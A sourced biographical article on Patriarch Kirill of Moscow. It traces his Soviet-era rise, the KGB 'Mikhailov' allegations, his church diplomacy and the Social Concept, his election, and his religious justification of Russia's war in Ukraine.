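# Patriarch Kirill of Moscow: from Leningrad seminary to head of the Russian Orthodox Church

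## How did Vladimir Gundyaev rise in the Soviet-era church?

Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, born Vladimir Mikhailovich Gundyaev in Leningrad (now St Petersburg) on 20 November 1946, has led the Russian Orthodox Church since February 2009. *Патриарх Московский и всея Руси Кирилл. Биография* (Chagalidze, 2026) counts him as its sixteenth head. Kirill became a monk at 22, the church's envoy in Geneva at 24 and an archbishop at 30, under an officially atheist government that had imprisoned his father and grandfather.

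Bishops run an Orthodox church, and senior bishops below the patriarch are called metropolitans. In Russia, a Local Council of bishops, clergy and laity elects the patriarch, who governs with the Holy Synod, a standing committee of thirteen that he chairs. The full assembly of bishops formally outranks the Synod but seldom meets. Bremer (2009), in *Der neue Patriarch der Russischen Orthodoxen Kirche, Kirill I*, notes that the patriarch has only one vote in the Synod, so formally he cannot set the church's course alone. The church's central administration is called the Moscow Patriarchate.

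In Soviet times a second chain of command ran alongside this one. A government office, the Council for Religious Affairs, dealt with the bishops in public, while the KGB department responsible for religion worked behind it. *The Patriarch and the KGB* (Corley, 2000), a review of the archive evidence on Kirill's predecessor, Alexy II, reports that the KGB made every senior clerical appointment and passed it through the Council. The church spokesman whom Corley was answering denied that Alexy had been an agent, but conceded that all bishops had to communicate with the Council and that it forwarded all its materials to the KGB. Foreign postings needed more approvals. To send priests to parishes in Brazil and Uruguay, the church had to satisfy the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Council and the Communist Party's propaganda department. In July 1970, the year before Kirill left for Geneva, the KGB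 leadership approved a briefing paper on using the church for counter-espionage at home and abroad.

### Family and seminary

Much of what is known about the family comes from *Dem Bösen widerstehen und das Gute stärken* (2001), an interview Kirill gave to the church journal Zerkov’ i vremia. His grandfather Vasily spent the 1920s fighting the Renovationists, a breakaway movement that the Soviet security police had fostered to split the church. Vasily and a cousin opened a candle workshop and refused to supply Renovationist parishes that would not return to the church. Kirill says his grandfather spent about thirty years in captivity for his opposition. The church's official biography, *His Holiness Patriarch Kirill of Moscow and All Russia*, lists Vasily among the prisoners of Solovki, the island camp in the White Sea. He became a priest only in the 1950s and served a village in Bashkiria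 until he was 90 and blind.

Kirill's father, Mikhail, studied theology until the authorities closed his courses, and later trained as an engineer. A few days before his wedding the police arrested him and sent him to Kolyma, in the far north-east, and he spent more than three years in camps and exile. In 2001 Kirill gave the reason as singing in a church choir while enrolled at a secular institute. In the state news agency's birthday tribute, RIA Novosti's *Жизнь, принадлежащая Богу и Церкви* (2026), the offence is writing the word "God" with a capital letter. Both may have played a part. (The family history reaches the public mainly through Kirill and friendly institutions, and details like this one shift.)

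Kirill's father, Mikhail, became a priest in 1947. Leningrad's finance office then billed him for about 120,000 roubles of tax on income he never earned. Officials confiscated the family's belongings, friends raised the money, and the repayments continued until Kirill left for Geneva. At school, Kirill refused to join the Pioneers, the Communist children's organisation, and, as Bremer notes, suffered for it.

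Gundyaev left home at 15 because money was short, and he drew maps for a geological expedition while finishing school. He planned to take a physics degree before entering the seminary. His elder brother Nikolai, already a student there, got him an appointment with the new metropolitan of Leningrad, Nikodim (Rotov), who opposed the plan. Nikodim told him that the Soviet Union had enough physicists and mathematicians but too few priests, and that the seminary might not be able to take him later. Gundyaev enrolled in the seminary in 1965.

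Gundyaev lived as an ordinary student for about half a year. Early in 1966 Nikodim made him his personal secretary and told him to pass two years' examinations in one. According to his official biography, he finished an eight-year course in four years. He later recalled sleepless nights. On 3 April 1969 he took monastic vows before Nikodim, who gave him the name Kirill, then ordained him deacon four days later and priest on 1 June. Orthodox bishops come from the monastic clergy, so the vows made it possible for him to rise to high office. He graduated from the Leningrad academy in 1970 and stayed on to teach dogmatic theology.

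*The priest the Communists could not silence* (2009), an unsigned column reposted on the blog Clerical Whispers, attributes this early rise to nepotism and calls Kirill a relative of Nikodim. That is hard to reconcile with Kirill's story of a nervous trolleybus ride to an appointment booked through the chancery. Bremer's explanation is more mundane but better, and it also covers other bishops of the same age. The persecutions before the war had removed most of the men who would have filled the senior posts, so the church had to promote young monks quickly.

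### What Nikodim stood for

Nikodim, born in 1929, ran the Leningrad diocese and the Department for External Church Relations, which served as the Patriarchate's foreign ministry and in those years also decided much of its domestic policy. He stood for ecumenism, the effort to bring divided churches closer together, and for loyalty to the Soviet state. These aims were connected, because officials who found the church useful abroad had a reason to keep it open at home. Bremer repeats a saying attributed to Nikodim, that the state must never again notice it can live without the church.

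In 2001 Kirill described the bargain behind the church's work abroad. Russian priests abroad were good propaganda, he said, because their presence suggested that religious life existed and that complaints of persecution were unfounded. But they were also real priests, who made friends among foreign Christians and told them about the church's troubles. He called this work a kind of lifebelt for the whole church and said foreign support had helped halt the persecution begun by Nikita Khrushchev. The dates support him only partly. The Russian church joined the World Council of Churches, a Geneva-based fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, at the end of 1961. That same year a new regulation took control of parishes away from their priests, which cleared the way for mass closures, and the state was already closing about two-thirds of some 20,000 working churches. Membership did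 not prevent those closures, though it may have made it more awkward for the state to close the rest.

Nikodim's interest in Rome seems to have been more than tactical. The Spanish Jesuit Miguel Arranz lectured on liturgy at the Leningrad academy from 1969. Nikodim died of cardiac arrest in the Vatican on 5 September 1978, during an audience with Pope John Paul I. *The Death of Metropolitan Nikodim of Leningrad* gathers eyewitness accounts in which the pope tells the Roman clergy that he had never heard such beautiful words about the church as Nikodim's. Cardinal Johannes Willebrands, who handled the Vatican's relations with other churches, went to Leningrad for the funeral and spoke of him as a friend.

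Nikodim trained his young secretary in church diplomacy. Gundyaev was 21 when he attended the World Council of Churches assembly at Uppsala in 1968. In 1971 Nikodim sent him to a meeting of Syndesmos, a world fellowship of Orthodox youth, with two signed letters. One announced that the Russian church's schools were joining, and the other postponed the decision. Nikodim let him choose which to deliver, and he handed over the first.

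### Geneva, 1971 to 1974

Nikodim had raised the possibility of Kirill studying further, probably at Oxford. Instead, on 19 October 1971, the Holy Synod appointed Kirill its representative at the World Council of Churches. Nikodim told him that Kirill's generation had to work and that the next would study at Oxford.

The representative spoke for the Patriarchate at the council and passed news between the two. Kirill described travelling to Moscow to tell the Council for Religious Affairs that repressing individual believers damaged the country's prestige. If his foreign colleagues had overlooked a grievance, he said, he and other Russian clergy would point it out so that the foreigners would issue a statement the Russians could give to their own government. He gave the example of Nizhny Novgorod, where the only church was so crowded that people fainted during services and the campaign for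 a second took years. He also told Zerkov’ i vremia that such pressure had helped to free several imprisoned dissidents. He withheld their names because some had since become critics of the Patriarchate, so the claim cannot be checked.

The Soviet state had its own aims for the post. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s church leader Patriarch Kirill spied for KGB in Geneva in 1970s* cites the German theologian Gerhard Besier, who wrote that the KGB hoped to stop the World Council from criticising Soviet restrictions on religion and to turn its criticism on the United States and its allies. Gleb Yakunin, a dissident priest who later read KGB files as a member of parliament, likewise said in Christianity Today's *The KGB Files* (1992) that agents inside the churches had tried to influence the council.

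The council's record fits that aim well. It first debated religious liberty in the Soviet Union at Nairobi in 1975, fourteen years after the Russian church had joined. An open letter from Yakunin, whom the church had suspended from service as a priest, prompted the debate, as Walters (1994) recounts in *The Defrocking of Fr Gleb Yakunin*. Kirill may well have been lobbying quietly throughout, but quiet lobbying also suited a government that disliked public debate.

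### Rector, bishop, and the move to Smolensk

Kirill came home to become rector of the Leningrad seminary and academy on 26 December 1974, aged 28. He became bishop of Vyborg in March 1976 and archbishop in September 1977. By his own figures, enrolment grew from about 130 to about 400 in ten years, and roughly a quarter of the students already had degrees. He brought in foreign professors and opened a department for choir directors that admitted women. He then added theology to their courses, telling sceptics that these women would one day teach religion in schools. He recalled that people tapped their foreheads in response. He later called the rectorship the happiest time of his life.

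It ended on 26 December 1984 with a transfer to Smolensk, a provincial city four hours by train from Moscow. The diocese had 35 churches, most of them rural and in disrepair. Kirill said he learned the reason for the transfer only in 2001, from a local magazine. In it, a former head of the Smolensk KGB told a reader that the Leningrad KGB had telegraphed the party's Central Committee, asking it to remove Kirill because he was too active. Kirill said the telegram was signed by Oleg Kalugin, whom he described as head of the Leningrad KGB at the time. The column on Clerical Whispers, whose author had been Kirill's guest in Smolensk, attributes the transfer to his high-profile attempts to reform theological education, which annoyed the communist authorities.

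These explanations partly agree, since in both the problem was that the rector was too energetic. Neither is backed by documents. Kirill was repeating a magazine's report of an officer's recollection, and the column gives no source.

The demotion was also incomplete. According to the official biography, his work with the parishes in Finland, his place on the Synod's commission for Christian unity and his post in the Leningrad branch of the external department all ended in 1984. But he kept the seats he had held since 1975 on the World Council's Central and Executive Committees, and reportedly never missed a meeting. So the authorities who wanted him out of Leningrad still let him represent the church abroad.

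In Smolensk he began repairing churches with cash that priests collected and passed to him secretly, because Soviet law forbade rich parishes to help poor ones. *Two days with Patriarch Kirill before he was patriarch* (Forest, 2012) describes the writer Jim Forest's visit in July 1987. Kirill told him that the trouble for churches in the West was secularism and "the consumer psychology", and that Russia might face the same within a few years. Kirill still had this worry after the Soviet Union collapsed. He also drafted a new church statute, which the council of 1988 adopted during celebrations of a thousand years of Russian Christianity. The next year he took over Nikodim's old department.

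### The KGB and "Mikhailov"

The claim that Kirill worked for the KGB under the code name Mikhailov predates the Swiss headlines of 2023. The best evidence for it comes from a parliamentary commission, whose members included Yakunin, that gained access to KGB files on the churches after the failed coup of August 1991. *Freedom and the Captive Mind*, a study of Yakunin's life, describes the commission's method. KGB officers referred to their church sources only by code name, and Yakunin could not find the registers of real names. A journalist on the commission therefore compared the agents' foreign trips with journeys reported in the Patriarchate's journal, and identified three of the agents as metropolitans. The speaker of parliament ended the commission's access in February 1992, about four months after it began and shortly after a visit from Patriarch Alexy II.

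Corley set out the case against Kirill in a 2018 paper, "The Mikhailov Files", using documents from the same Moscow archives. Damian Thompson, who summarises it in The Spectator, thinks the code name "Mikhailov" probably came from Kirill's patronymic, Mikhailovich. Matching the agent's reported trips to Kirill's can be persuasive, especially over many trips, but it remains an inference, and researchers published only brief extracts from the Moscow reports. The file on Alexy II is much fuller. An Estonian KGB report gives agent "Drozdov" a year of birth, a theology degree, a recruitment date in February 1958 and a planned promotion to bishop of Tallinn, which Alexy later received.

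In February 2023 two Swiss Sunday newspapers, Sonntagszeitung and Le Matin Dimanche, wrote that a police file from the Swiss federal archives confirmed that "Monsignor Kirill" had worked for the KGB. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, the file contains 37 entries from July 1969 to February 1989, most of them about visas and entry to Switzerland. Two notes list him among Soviet officials against whom the Swiss had taken unspecified "measures". An anonymous acquaintance told Sonntagszeitung that Kirill was friendly and asked a lot of questions about exiles and clergy.

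The Swiss police label records what Swiss officers believed, and they had reason to suspect any Soviet citizen posted to Geneva. *Introduction* (2024), the opening chapter of a scholarly book on Soviet secret agents, notes that the entries lack specific details of any actual service and that the journalists relied on earlier Russian writing about Mikhailov. The file therefore adds little independent support for the identification. The public evidence also does not show how any recruitment took place, what he reported or whether anyone suffered for it.

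Kirill and the church declined to comment, and the World Council said it had no information. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Patriarch Kirill Spied in Switzerland for KGB in 70s* (2023), Kirill's nephew Mikhail Gundyaev, who now holds the Geneva post, insists that his uncle was not an agent. He says the KGB kept Kirill under "strict controls", but that this did not affect the sincerity of his work with other churches.

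Kirill had come close to the subject in 2001, when an interviewer raised claims that the secret services had recruited church workers and even planted atheists among the clergy. He spoke at length about the planted atheists, saying that two or three had turned up in Moscow, that everyone knew who they were, and that turning a spy into a convincing priest was practically impossible. About recruitment he said only that a priest in church diplomacy had to stay loyal to the state or bring repression on himself and others. But *Introduction* points out that most agents in religious communities were insiders whom the KGB had recruited, so planted agents, the possibility Kirill dismissed, were rarer.

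The general pattern makes it more likely that Kirill was an agent. Corley concluded that almost all senior leaders of every recognised faith were recruited agents. In *The ROC and the KGB*, a harshly critical history, Shumylo (2025) argues that from the late 1940s the Soviet services routinely used the Patriarchate's clergy for intelligence work abroad. It is very hard to believe that the state let a 24-year-old priest settle in Geneva, and accepted him as a bishop at 29, without the KGB having a say. Kirill was probably Mikhailov. What he did under that name is much less certain, and the Moscow archive that might show it has been closed to independent researchers since the commission lost its access.

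## How did he go from church diplomat to patriarch?

On 13 November 1989 Kirill took charge of the Department for External Church Relations (DECR), Nikodim's old office, and he kept the post for almost twenty years. It gave him a staff and a permanent seat on the Holy Synod, where he could vote on the church's main decisions. He handled relations with other Orthodox churches, Catholics, Protestants and other religions. As Soviet rule collapsed, he also took on much of the church's business with the government at home.

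### Running the department

In 2001 Kirill told Zerkov’ i vremia that this was the hardest period of his life. His interviewer, Hilarion Alfeyev, worked in the department, so the questions were friendly. Kirill had inherited a Soviet bureaucracy and had to rebuild it while finding salaries for people who could have earned far more elsewhere. He said the main job was to work out how a free church should deal with a democratic state. He also had to hold the church together as the Soviet republics separated, and he admitted that events in Ukraine and Estonia had been beyond the department's power.

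Much of this work was legal and political. According to the department's own biography, *His Holiness Patriarch Kirill of Moscow and All Rus'*, he represented the church on the commissions that drafted the Soviet and Russian religion laws of 1990 and the federal law of 1997. He helped form the church's response to the attempted coup of August 1991 and to the armed clash between president and parliament in October 1993. That December he invited Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist leaders to the department, where they agreed to set up an Interreligious Council. In 1994 he gave the Synod a plan for working with the armed forces. He also travelled to cities including Zurich, Tallinn, Athens, Odessa and Istanbul because of a dispute with the Patriarchate of Constantinople over Estonia's Orthodox parishes.

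He also sat on a Foreign Ministry advisory council, co-chaired the ministry's working group with the church and, from 2004, belonged to the president's council on religious associations. He knew the officials well long before he became patriarch. Bremer thinks Kirill held these posts more because he believed the church should help shape the world around it than because he wanted to be near power.

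In 1994 Kirill began a weekly television programme, *The Pastor's Word*, in which he spent 15 minutes answering viewers' questions or explaining the faith. For the first two years he worked from notes he had made for Sunday discussions at the Leningrad academy. Bremer credits the programme with making him familiar to Russians with no particular tie to the church.

Kirill remained bishop of Smolensk throughout, and his record there is the best evidence of how he led. DECR counts 166 parishes opened, 52 churches restored and 71 built in Smolensk and Kaliningrad during his time. Drawing on fieldwork that the sociologist Roman Lunkin did in the region in 2000, the historian Sergei Filatov reports in *Patriarch Kirill* (2012) that Kirill founded Orthodox kindergartens and schools and sent nearly every priest to work in prisons, hospitals or barracks. He was strict with his priests and rarely welcomed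 their initiatives outside projects he had started himself. There was almost no charity for the homeless and destitute, and Filatov saw no particular growth in the number of practising believers.

### The tobacco allegations

In the mid-1990s the church was allowed to import cigarettes duty-free. Journalists at Kommersant and Moskovsky Komsomolets accused Kirill, whose department allegedly handled the imports, of abusing this privilege for profit and nicknamed him the "Tobacco Metropolitan". The imports ended in 1997. In Net-Film's *Peak hour* (1997), a television interview, Andrei Razbash asked Kirill about the church's business dealings and who should pay to restore historic buildings.

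Kirill told Izvestia in 2002 that the allegations of profiteering were a political campaign against him. Alexander Pochinok, Russia's tax minister in 1999 and 2000, said in 2009 that Kirill had no part in any violations. Nathaniel Davis, an American historian of the Russian church, found no evidence that Kirill had embezzled money and thought the profits had more likely been spent on urgent church needs. The allegation that Kirill enriched himself remains unproven, though Davis took for granted that the church made money from cigarettes.

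### What he said in the 1990s

Some of Kirill's statements from the 1990s are hard to reconcile with his later reputation. Meduza's *As Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill turns 80* (2026) lists them. In May 1993 he warned that making nationalism the highest principle would legitimise the strife that divides humanity. He was speaking at the opening of the first World Russian People's Council, a forum of clergy, officials and nationalists that he had helped to found and that in 2024 called the war in Ukraine holy. In January 1998 he told a Dutch delegation, "Political involvement is unbecoming of the church." In September 1999 he called the separation of church and state "unquestionably good for the church".

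Meduza presents these quotations as the start of Kirill's shift from compassion to belligerence. His tone clearly changed, but his ideas probably changed less. In 1993 he objected to nationalism because it would break the brotherhood of all the peoples who lived in Russia then or had been part of it in the past. A Russian who regretted the loss of Ukraine could have made the same objection. By "political involvement" Kirill seems to have meant taking sides between parties, since in 2001 he said with pride that the church took its own positions on the main problems without identifying with any political force.

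Kirill was already criticising Western liberalism before he became patriarch. In a newspaper article of May 1999 he wrote that Orthodoxy puts God at the centre, so a humanism that puts humanity there is foreign to it. He added that the church could respect such humanism but never accept it as an unconditional good. Filatov quotes him telling Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2006 that democracy was first of all the harmonising of interests and that everything else was secondary. Under that definition, competitive elections and the separation of powers are not essential to democracy.

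Human rights became his main subject shortly before the election. rop.ru's *Freedom and Responsibility* includes speeches he gave in Moscow and Paris in 2007 and at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in March 2008. That June he presented the bishops with a church teaching on the subject. The German text, the Russian Orthodox Church's *Grundlagen der Lehre der Russischen Orthodoxen Kirche über die Würde, die Freiheit*, opens with the complaint that people often invoke human rights to promote views at odds with Christian teaching. Kirill's usual example was the gay pride parade. Catholic Exchange's *New Russian Patriarch* (2009) quotes him as saying in March 2007 that the law should stay out of citizens' private lives, but that society must oppose anyone who propagates sin.

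### The Social Concept of 2000

The fullest statement of what Kirill thought the church owed the state is the *Basis of the Social Concept*, which a council of bishops adopted in August 2000. He had directed the drafting since 1995. Orthodox churches seldom publish such documents, and his old department, the DECR, describes it in *The Basis of the Social Concept of the Russian Orthodox Church translated into Chinese* (2023) as the first structured position paper on Orthodox social teaching.

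In *Church and State*, the third chapter, the bishops teach that God did not originally intend the state but allowed it after Adam's fall because people needed protection from one another. Christians must therefore obey their rulers, whatever the rulers believe, and pray for them. But the state's value is earthly and temporary, and rulers who make their power absolute defeat its purpose.

The ideal is "symphony", a Byzantine model in which church and state support each other and neither intrudes on the other's work. A ninth-century legal text compares them to soul and body. The bishops concede that Byzantium never achieved this in pure form, and that only an Orthodox state could try. They ask a secular state not to interfere, but they reject the idea that religion should withdraw from public life. The church may judge what the authorities do and urge them to use their powers in particular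 cases, but the state makes the final decision.

This helps to explain how Kirill could praise the separation of church and state while seeking laws that favoured his church. He understood separation to mean that officials stayed out of church government, while bishops remained free to join public debates and ask officials for help.

If the state forces believers to renounce Christ or commit sinful acts, the church must refuse to obey. It can negotiate, ask citizens to change the law by democratic means, appeal to international bodies or call for peaceful civil disobedience. Individual Christians must also refuse to obey when lawful protest fails. In the second chapter, the Russian Orthodox Church commits itself to patriotism, including armed defence of the homeland, but condemns aggressive nationalism and any ranking of nations into better and worse. It promises to take no side in ethnic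 conflicts unless one party commits "evident aggression or injustice".

Bremer thought the much-quoted sentence on disobedience would matter little in practice, though he took it as a sign that the church wanted more independence. Filatov is much harsher about the document's politics. He finds most of it no different in principle from the teaching of other conservative Christian churches, but says that its ideal is Orthodox monarchy and that its rejection of political freedom and civil rights sets it apart. He is right about the monarchy, since the church describes old Russia in this chapter as more harmonious than Byzantium and treats democracy as something to put up with. But he goes too far in saying that the document rejects political freedom, because in it the church tells believers to use democratic procedures. The more serious weakness is that the bishops decide when disobedience is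 justified, and a leadership close to the government has little reason to decide that it is.

Filatov also notes that Alexy II never cited the document and that Boris Yeltsin's government had no use for it. Under Vladimir Putin, officials became more interested in the church's talk of a distinct "Russian civilisation", a term Kirill had brought into church language. That interest grew sharply after Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, when mass protests overturned a rigged presidential election.

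### Reunion with the church abroad

The promise to disobey had its one practical effect outside Russia. Émigré clergy had founded the Russian Orthodox Church Outside of Russia after the revolution, and they rejected the 1927 declaration in which Metropolitan Sergius, then leading the church in Moscow, pledged loyalty to the Soviet government. (Kirill's grandfather had taken instructions from Sergius in his campaign against the Renovationists.) The émigrés would reunite with Moscow only if it showed that it no longer thought this way.

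The Social Concept helped the Moscow Patriarchate reunite with the Russian Orthodox Church Outside of Russia by making one of the main obstacles easier to remove. The émigré church's *On the Relationship Between the Church and State* cites the passages on refusing obedience as evidence of the Patriarchate's position. According to the émigré church, its bishops assessed the relevant chapters favourably in October 2000, two months after Moscow adopted them. Alexy II and the émigré leader, Metropolitan Laurus, signed the act of reunion in Moscow on 17 May 2007. The reunion was Alexy's achievement as head of the church, but Kirill had supervised the Social Concept.

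### The succession

Alexy II died on 5 December 2008, aged 79 (Sedmitza.ru, 2009). The next day the Synod made Kirill locum tenens, the bishop who leads the church until it has a new patriarch. He ranked only fifth among the Synod's permanent members. DECR attributes the choice partly to his long experience with the church's most difficult outside relations. The post gave him eight weeks of national attention. At Alexy's funeral on 9 December, before President Dmitry Medvedev and Prime Minister Putin, he compared the church Alexy had taken over to a patient just out of bed, and said the church was no longer weak. On 6 January he preached to both men again at the Christmas Eve service and blamed the financial crisis on greed.

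Kirill had two main rivals. Metropolitan Kliment of Kaluga managed the Patriarchate's administration and seemed less keen than Kirill on closer ties with other churches. Metropolitan Filaret of Minsk was a respected elder, but people worried about his health.

Conservatives published an open letter on the website Pravaya.ru on 31 December, demanding that Kirill renounce the view that the Orthodox and Catholic churches were divided parts of one church and citing an interview he had given in 1991. Hilarion, who had interviewed Kirill in 2001 and was now a bishop, replied on 13 January that Kirill had repeatedly disavowed that view and that the letter was meant to damage a candidate. People also argued about the delegates, who included the governor of Omsk, the wife of another governor and several businessmen.

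Kirill had learned from Nikodim to talk to other Christians, and in Smolensk he had the Bible read in modern Russian instead of Church Slavonic. He was good on television, and he had persuaded a cautious church to publish opinions on modern life. Educated believers who were tired of weak parishes and poor religious teaching saw this record as a sign that he would modernise the church. Filatov says that the deacon Andrei Kuraev popularised the label "crisis manager" for him. Conservatives feared, from the same record, that he would compromise the faith.

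Before the vote, Kirill said, "I speak out categorically against any reforms," according to Christianity Today's *Russia's New Patriarch* (2009). He was probably sincere about doctrine and worship, but his record suggested that he would make the church more disciplined and better organised, with power concentrated at the top. Filatov expected him to need the state's help to do this, and the religion writer Alexander Nezhny predicted that the Kremlin and the church would grow closer.

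The Local Council met in Moscow on 27 January 2009. Filaret withdrew before the vote and asked his supporters to back Kirill, which left Kliment as the only opponent. Kirill won 508 of 702 votes, about 72 per cent, in a secret ballot. DECR describes the election as unusually open, citing lively press discussion of the candidates. Filatov adds that police broke up church dissenters' pickets and demonstrations, and that independent religious websites went offline. Kirill's majority was too large for either fact to make the result doubtful, but the authorities were clearly willing to protect the council from its critics.

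On 1 February the church enthroned Kirill in Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, with Medvedev and Putin among the guests. He told the congregation that a patriarch carries a cross too heavy for one person. The next day, at a Kremlin reception for the bishops, he called symphony the ideal relationship between church and state but conceded that Russia could not yet fully attain it.

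## What has he done as patriarch, and how has he justified the war in Ukraine?

When Kirill took office, most Russians called themselves Orthodox but few went to church regularly. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls the post-Soviet religious revival "unchurched" because it began and largely remained outside the parishes. Alexy II had concentrated on recovering and rebuilding churches, and Kirill wanted to fill them. In a review of Kirill's first year, Malashenko (2010) described him as a pragmatist who knew that the church could lose its influence. Kirill aimed his missionary work at people with an Orthodox background who had drifted away, and he involved the church in more areas of public life.

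The state was quick to help Kirill. In July 2009 President Medvedev agreed to two things the church had wanted for years: lessons in religious culture at state schools and paid chaplains in the armed forces. A law of November 2010 let religious bodies reclaim buildings that the Soviet state had confiscated. Kirill also split the church's territory into smaller dioceses, raising their number from 159 in 2009 to more than 300 within about ten years. This brought bishops closer to their parishes, but it also gave him many bishops who owed him their posts. The full assembly of bishops had not met for more than four years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

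### The turn of 2012

In December 2011 tens of thousands of Muscovites demonstrated against fraud in the parliamentary election, and many also opposed Putin's plan to return as president. Kirill was sympathetic at first. In his Christmas interview of 7 January 2012 he said it was a very bad sign if a government could not hear protest. By 1 February he was saying that Orthodox people did not know how to demonstrate and prayed in silence instead.

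A week later, and four weeks before the presidential election, Kirill received Putin and other religious leaders at the Danilov Monastery. He compared the 1990s to the invasions by Napoleon and Hitler, and said Russia had escaped the crisis "by a miracle of God, with the active participation of the country's leadership". Journalists slightly overstated this by reporting that he had called Putin's rule a miracle of God. But he then credited Putin personally with a huge part in straightening out the country's history, in effect endorsing him.

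On 21 February members of the punk group Pussy Riot performed a "punk prayer" in the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, asking the Mother of God to drive Putin out and accusing Kirill of believing in Putin rather than God. Kirill called the performance blasphemy, and in April he led a mass prayer outside the cathedral in defence of the faith. A court later sentenced three of the group's members to two years in prison for hooliganism motivated by religious hatred, though one soon had her sentence suspended. Church leaders asked for mercy only after the verdict.

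Zwahlen's *Kirill, Kirche und Krieg* (Nachrichtendienst Östliche Kirchen, 2026) dates Kirill's abrupt "conservative turn" to both the protests and the Pussy Riot scandal. The protests probably mattered more, since he praised Putin almost two weeks before the group's punk prayer. The scandal then made it easier for him to treat critics of the church as enemies of the faith. Zwahlen also notes that Kirill was among the bishops who tried to join faith, patriotism and closeness to the army as early as the 1990s, so he changed less in 2012 than his liberal admirers thought.

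### What church and state gained

Putin gained a moral vocabulary. His government increasingly presented itself as the defender of "traditional values" against a decadent West, and the patriarch could make that case with more authority than an official. The message was also useful abroad. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the church television channel Spas that he coordinated work abroad with Kirill in confidential talks and that these values were a powerful instrument of Russian foreign policy. Thiermeyer (2026), in *Patriarch Kyrill mit achtzig Jahren*, a severe Catholic critique, reads this as an official admission that the state uses the patriarch's authority politically.

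The church gained favourable laws, property and status. In 2013 parliament made it a crime to offend believers' feelings in public, with up to three years in prison for doing so in a place of worship. The constitutional amendments of 2020 added a mention of God, which Kirill had requested, and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. In 2023 Putin gave the church Andrei Rublev's *Trinity*, the most famous Russian icon, although museum conservators objected that moving it would damage it.

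Kirill did not always get what he wanted. In 2015 he asked parliament to stop funding abortions through public health insurance, but it did not do so. Cichowlas (2017) describes a plan to give the church St Isaac's Cathedral, a state museum in St Petersburg. The city's largely secular middle class protested. Kirill waited a month, then called the gift a symbol of national reconciliation, but the authorities let the plan lapse. The church generally seems to have got what it asked for when this required little of the Kremlin, but not when it risked annoying a large part of the public.

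### The "Russian world" and Ukraine

In November 2009 Kirill gave a speech on the "Russian world" to a state-backed foundation of the same name. He said that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus form the core of one civilisation, held together by the Orthodox faith, Russian language and culture, a common historical memory and similar ideas about how society should develop. He accepted that they were independent states and proposed the Russian world as a supranational project. He also uses a more religious term, "Holy Rus". According to *Herzloser Hirte*, a profile on the German Catholic site katholisch.de, this term conveys even more strongly that the three countries are inseparable.

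Ukraine matters to this idea because the Moscow church traces its origin to the baptism of Prince Vladimir of Kyiv in 988. If Ukrainians are a separate people with a separate church, Moscow's claim to be the centre of the whole tradition becomes much weaker. Ukraine also mattered for a practical reason, because about a third of the Patriarchate's parishes were there.

Kirill was once careful because of those parishes. When Putin annexed Crimea in March 2014, Kirill could still hope to lead believers on both sides of the border. He stayed away from the Kremlin ceremony and left the Crimean dioceses under the Ukrainian branch of his church until June 2022.

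### Pope Francis and the break with Constantinople

On 12 February 2016 Kirill met Pope Francis at Havana airport, the first meeting between a pope and a patriarch of Moscow. They signed a declaration that dealt mainly with persecuted Christians in the Middle East and with the family. Nikodim had taught Kirill this kind of church diplomacy, but it broke down over the war in Ukraine. After a video call in March 2022, Francis told an Italian newspaper that Kirill had spent 20 minutes reading out justifications for the invasion. Francis said he had replied that the two of them were not clerics of the state, and he warned that a patriarch must not become "Putin's altar boy".

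The quarrel with Constantinople did more damage. Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople ranks first in honour among Orthodox bishops but does not have a pope's power over them. In October 2018 he and his synod agreed to grant autocephaly, or full independence, to a new Ukrainian church, and withdrew the 1686 letter on which Moscow based its authority over Kyiv. Within days Kirill's Synod broke communion with Constantinople, so members of the two churches could no longer share the sacraments. Bartholomew formally recognised the Orthodox Church of Ukraine in January 2019.

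The heads of the churches of Alexandria, Greece and Cyprus later recognised the Ukrainian church as well. Moscow then began recruiting parishes in Africa, which is part of Alexandria's territory. Its apparent reasoning, as Anderson (2021) explains in *NEWS 2021*, was that Alexandria had fallen into schism by recognising the Ukrainian church, so Africa was open to others. By the time of the invasion, the other Orthodox leaders who might have restrained Kirill had either broken with him or had little influence over him.

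### His case for the war

On 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, Kirill asked all sides to avoid civilian casualties and did not say who had started the fighting. He gave his explanation for the war on 6 March, in a sermon for the last Sunday before Lent. He said that for eight years outside powers had tried to destroy what existed in the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine that Russian-backed separatists had partly held since 2014. According to Kirill, its people had refused the values of those who claim to rule the world, and the test of loyalty to that world was whether a country would hold a gay pride parade.

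Kirill argued that a parade was a public demand that people stop calling sin a sin, and that a civilisation that gave in to it would end. He concluded that the conflict was about human salvation and that Russia had entered a struggle of "not a physical, but a metaphysical significance". He was speaking on the Sunday when Orthodox Christians ask one another's forgiveness, and he said that forgiveness without justice was surrender.

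Four days later he gave a more political account in a letter to the World Council of Churches, whose acting general secretary had asked him to help stop the war. He blamed NATO's expansion and Western efforts to turn Ukrainians against Russians, and counted the new Ukrainian church as part of those efforts. In May he said that Russia had never attacked anyone and had only defended its borders.

Putin ordered a partial mobilisation on 21 September. Preaching on 25 September, Kirill called the fighting fratricidal and said the church prayed for it to end quickly. He then told his congregation that a man who dies doing his military duty sacrifices himself for others, and that this sacrifice washes away all his sins. He also ordered priests to read a new prayer for Holy Rus at every liturgy. In it they tell God that those who want war have risen against Holy Rus to divide its one people, and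 they ask him for victory.

At a congress Kirill chaired in the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour on 27 March 2024, the World Russian People's Council, which he heads, approved a declaration calling the invasion a "Holy War" in defence of the single spiritual space of Holy Rus. The declaration described Russia as the biblical power that restrains evil, opposing a West that it said had "fallen into Satanism". It also said that all of Ukraine should come under Russia's exclusive influence after the war. The council cannot define church doctrine, which gives Kirill some room to distance himself from the declaration's wording, but he has not disowned it.

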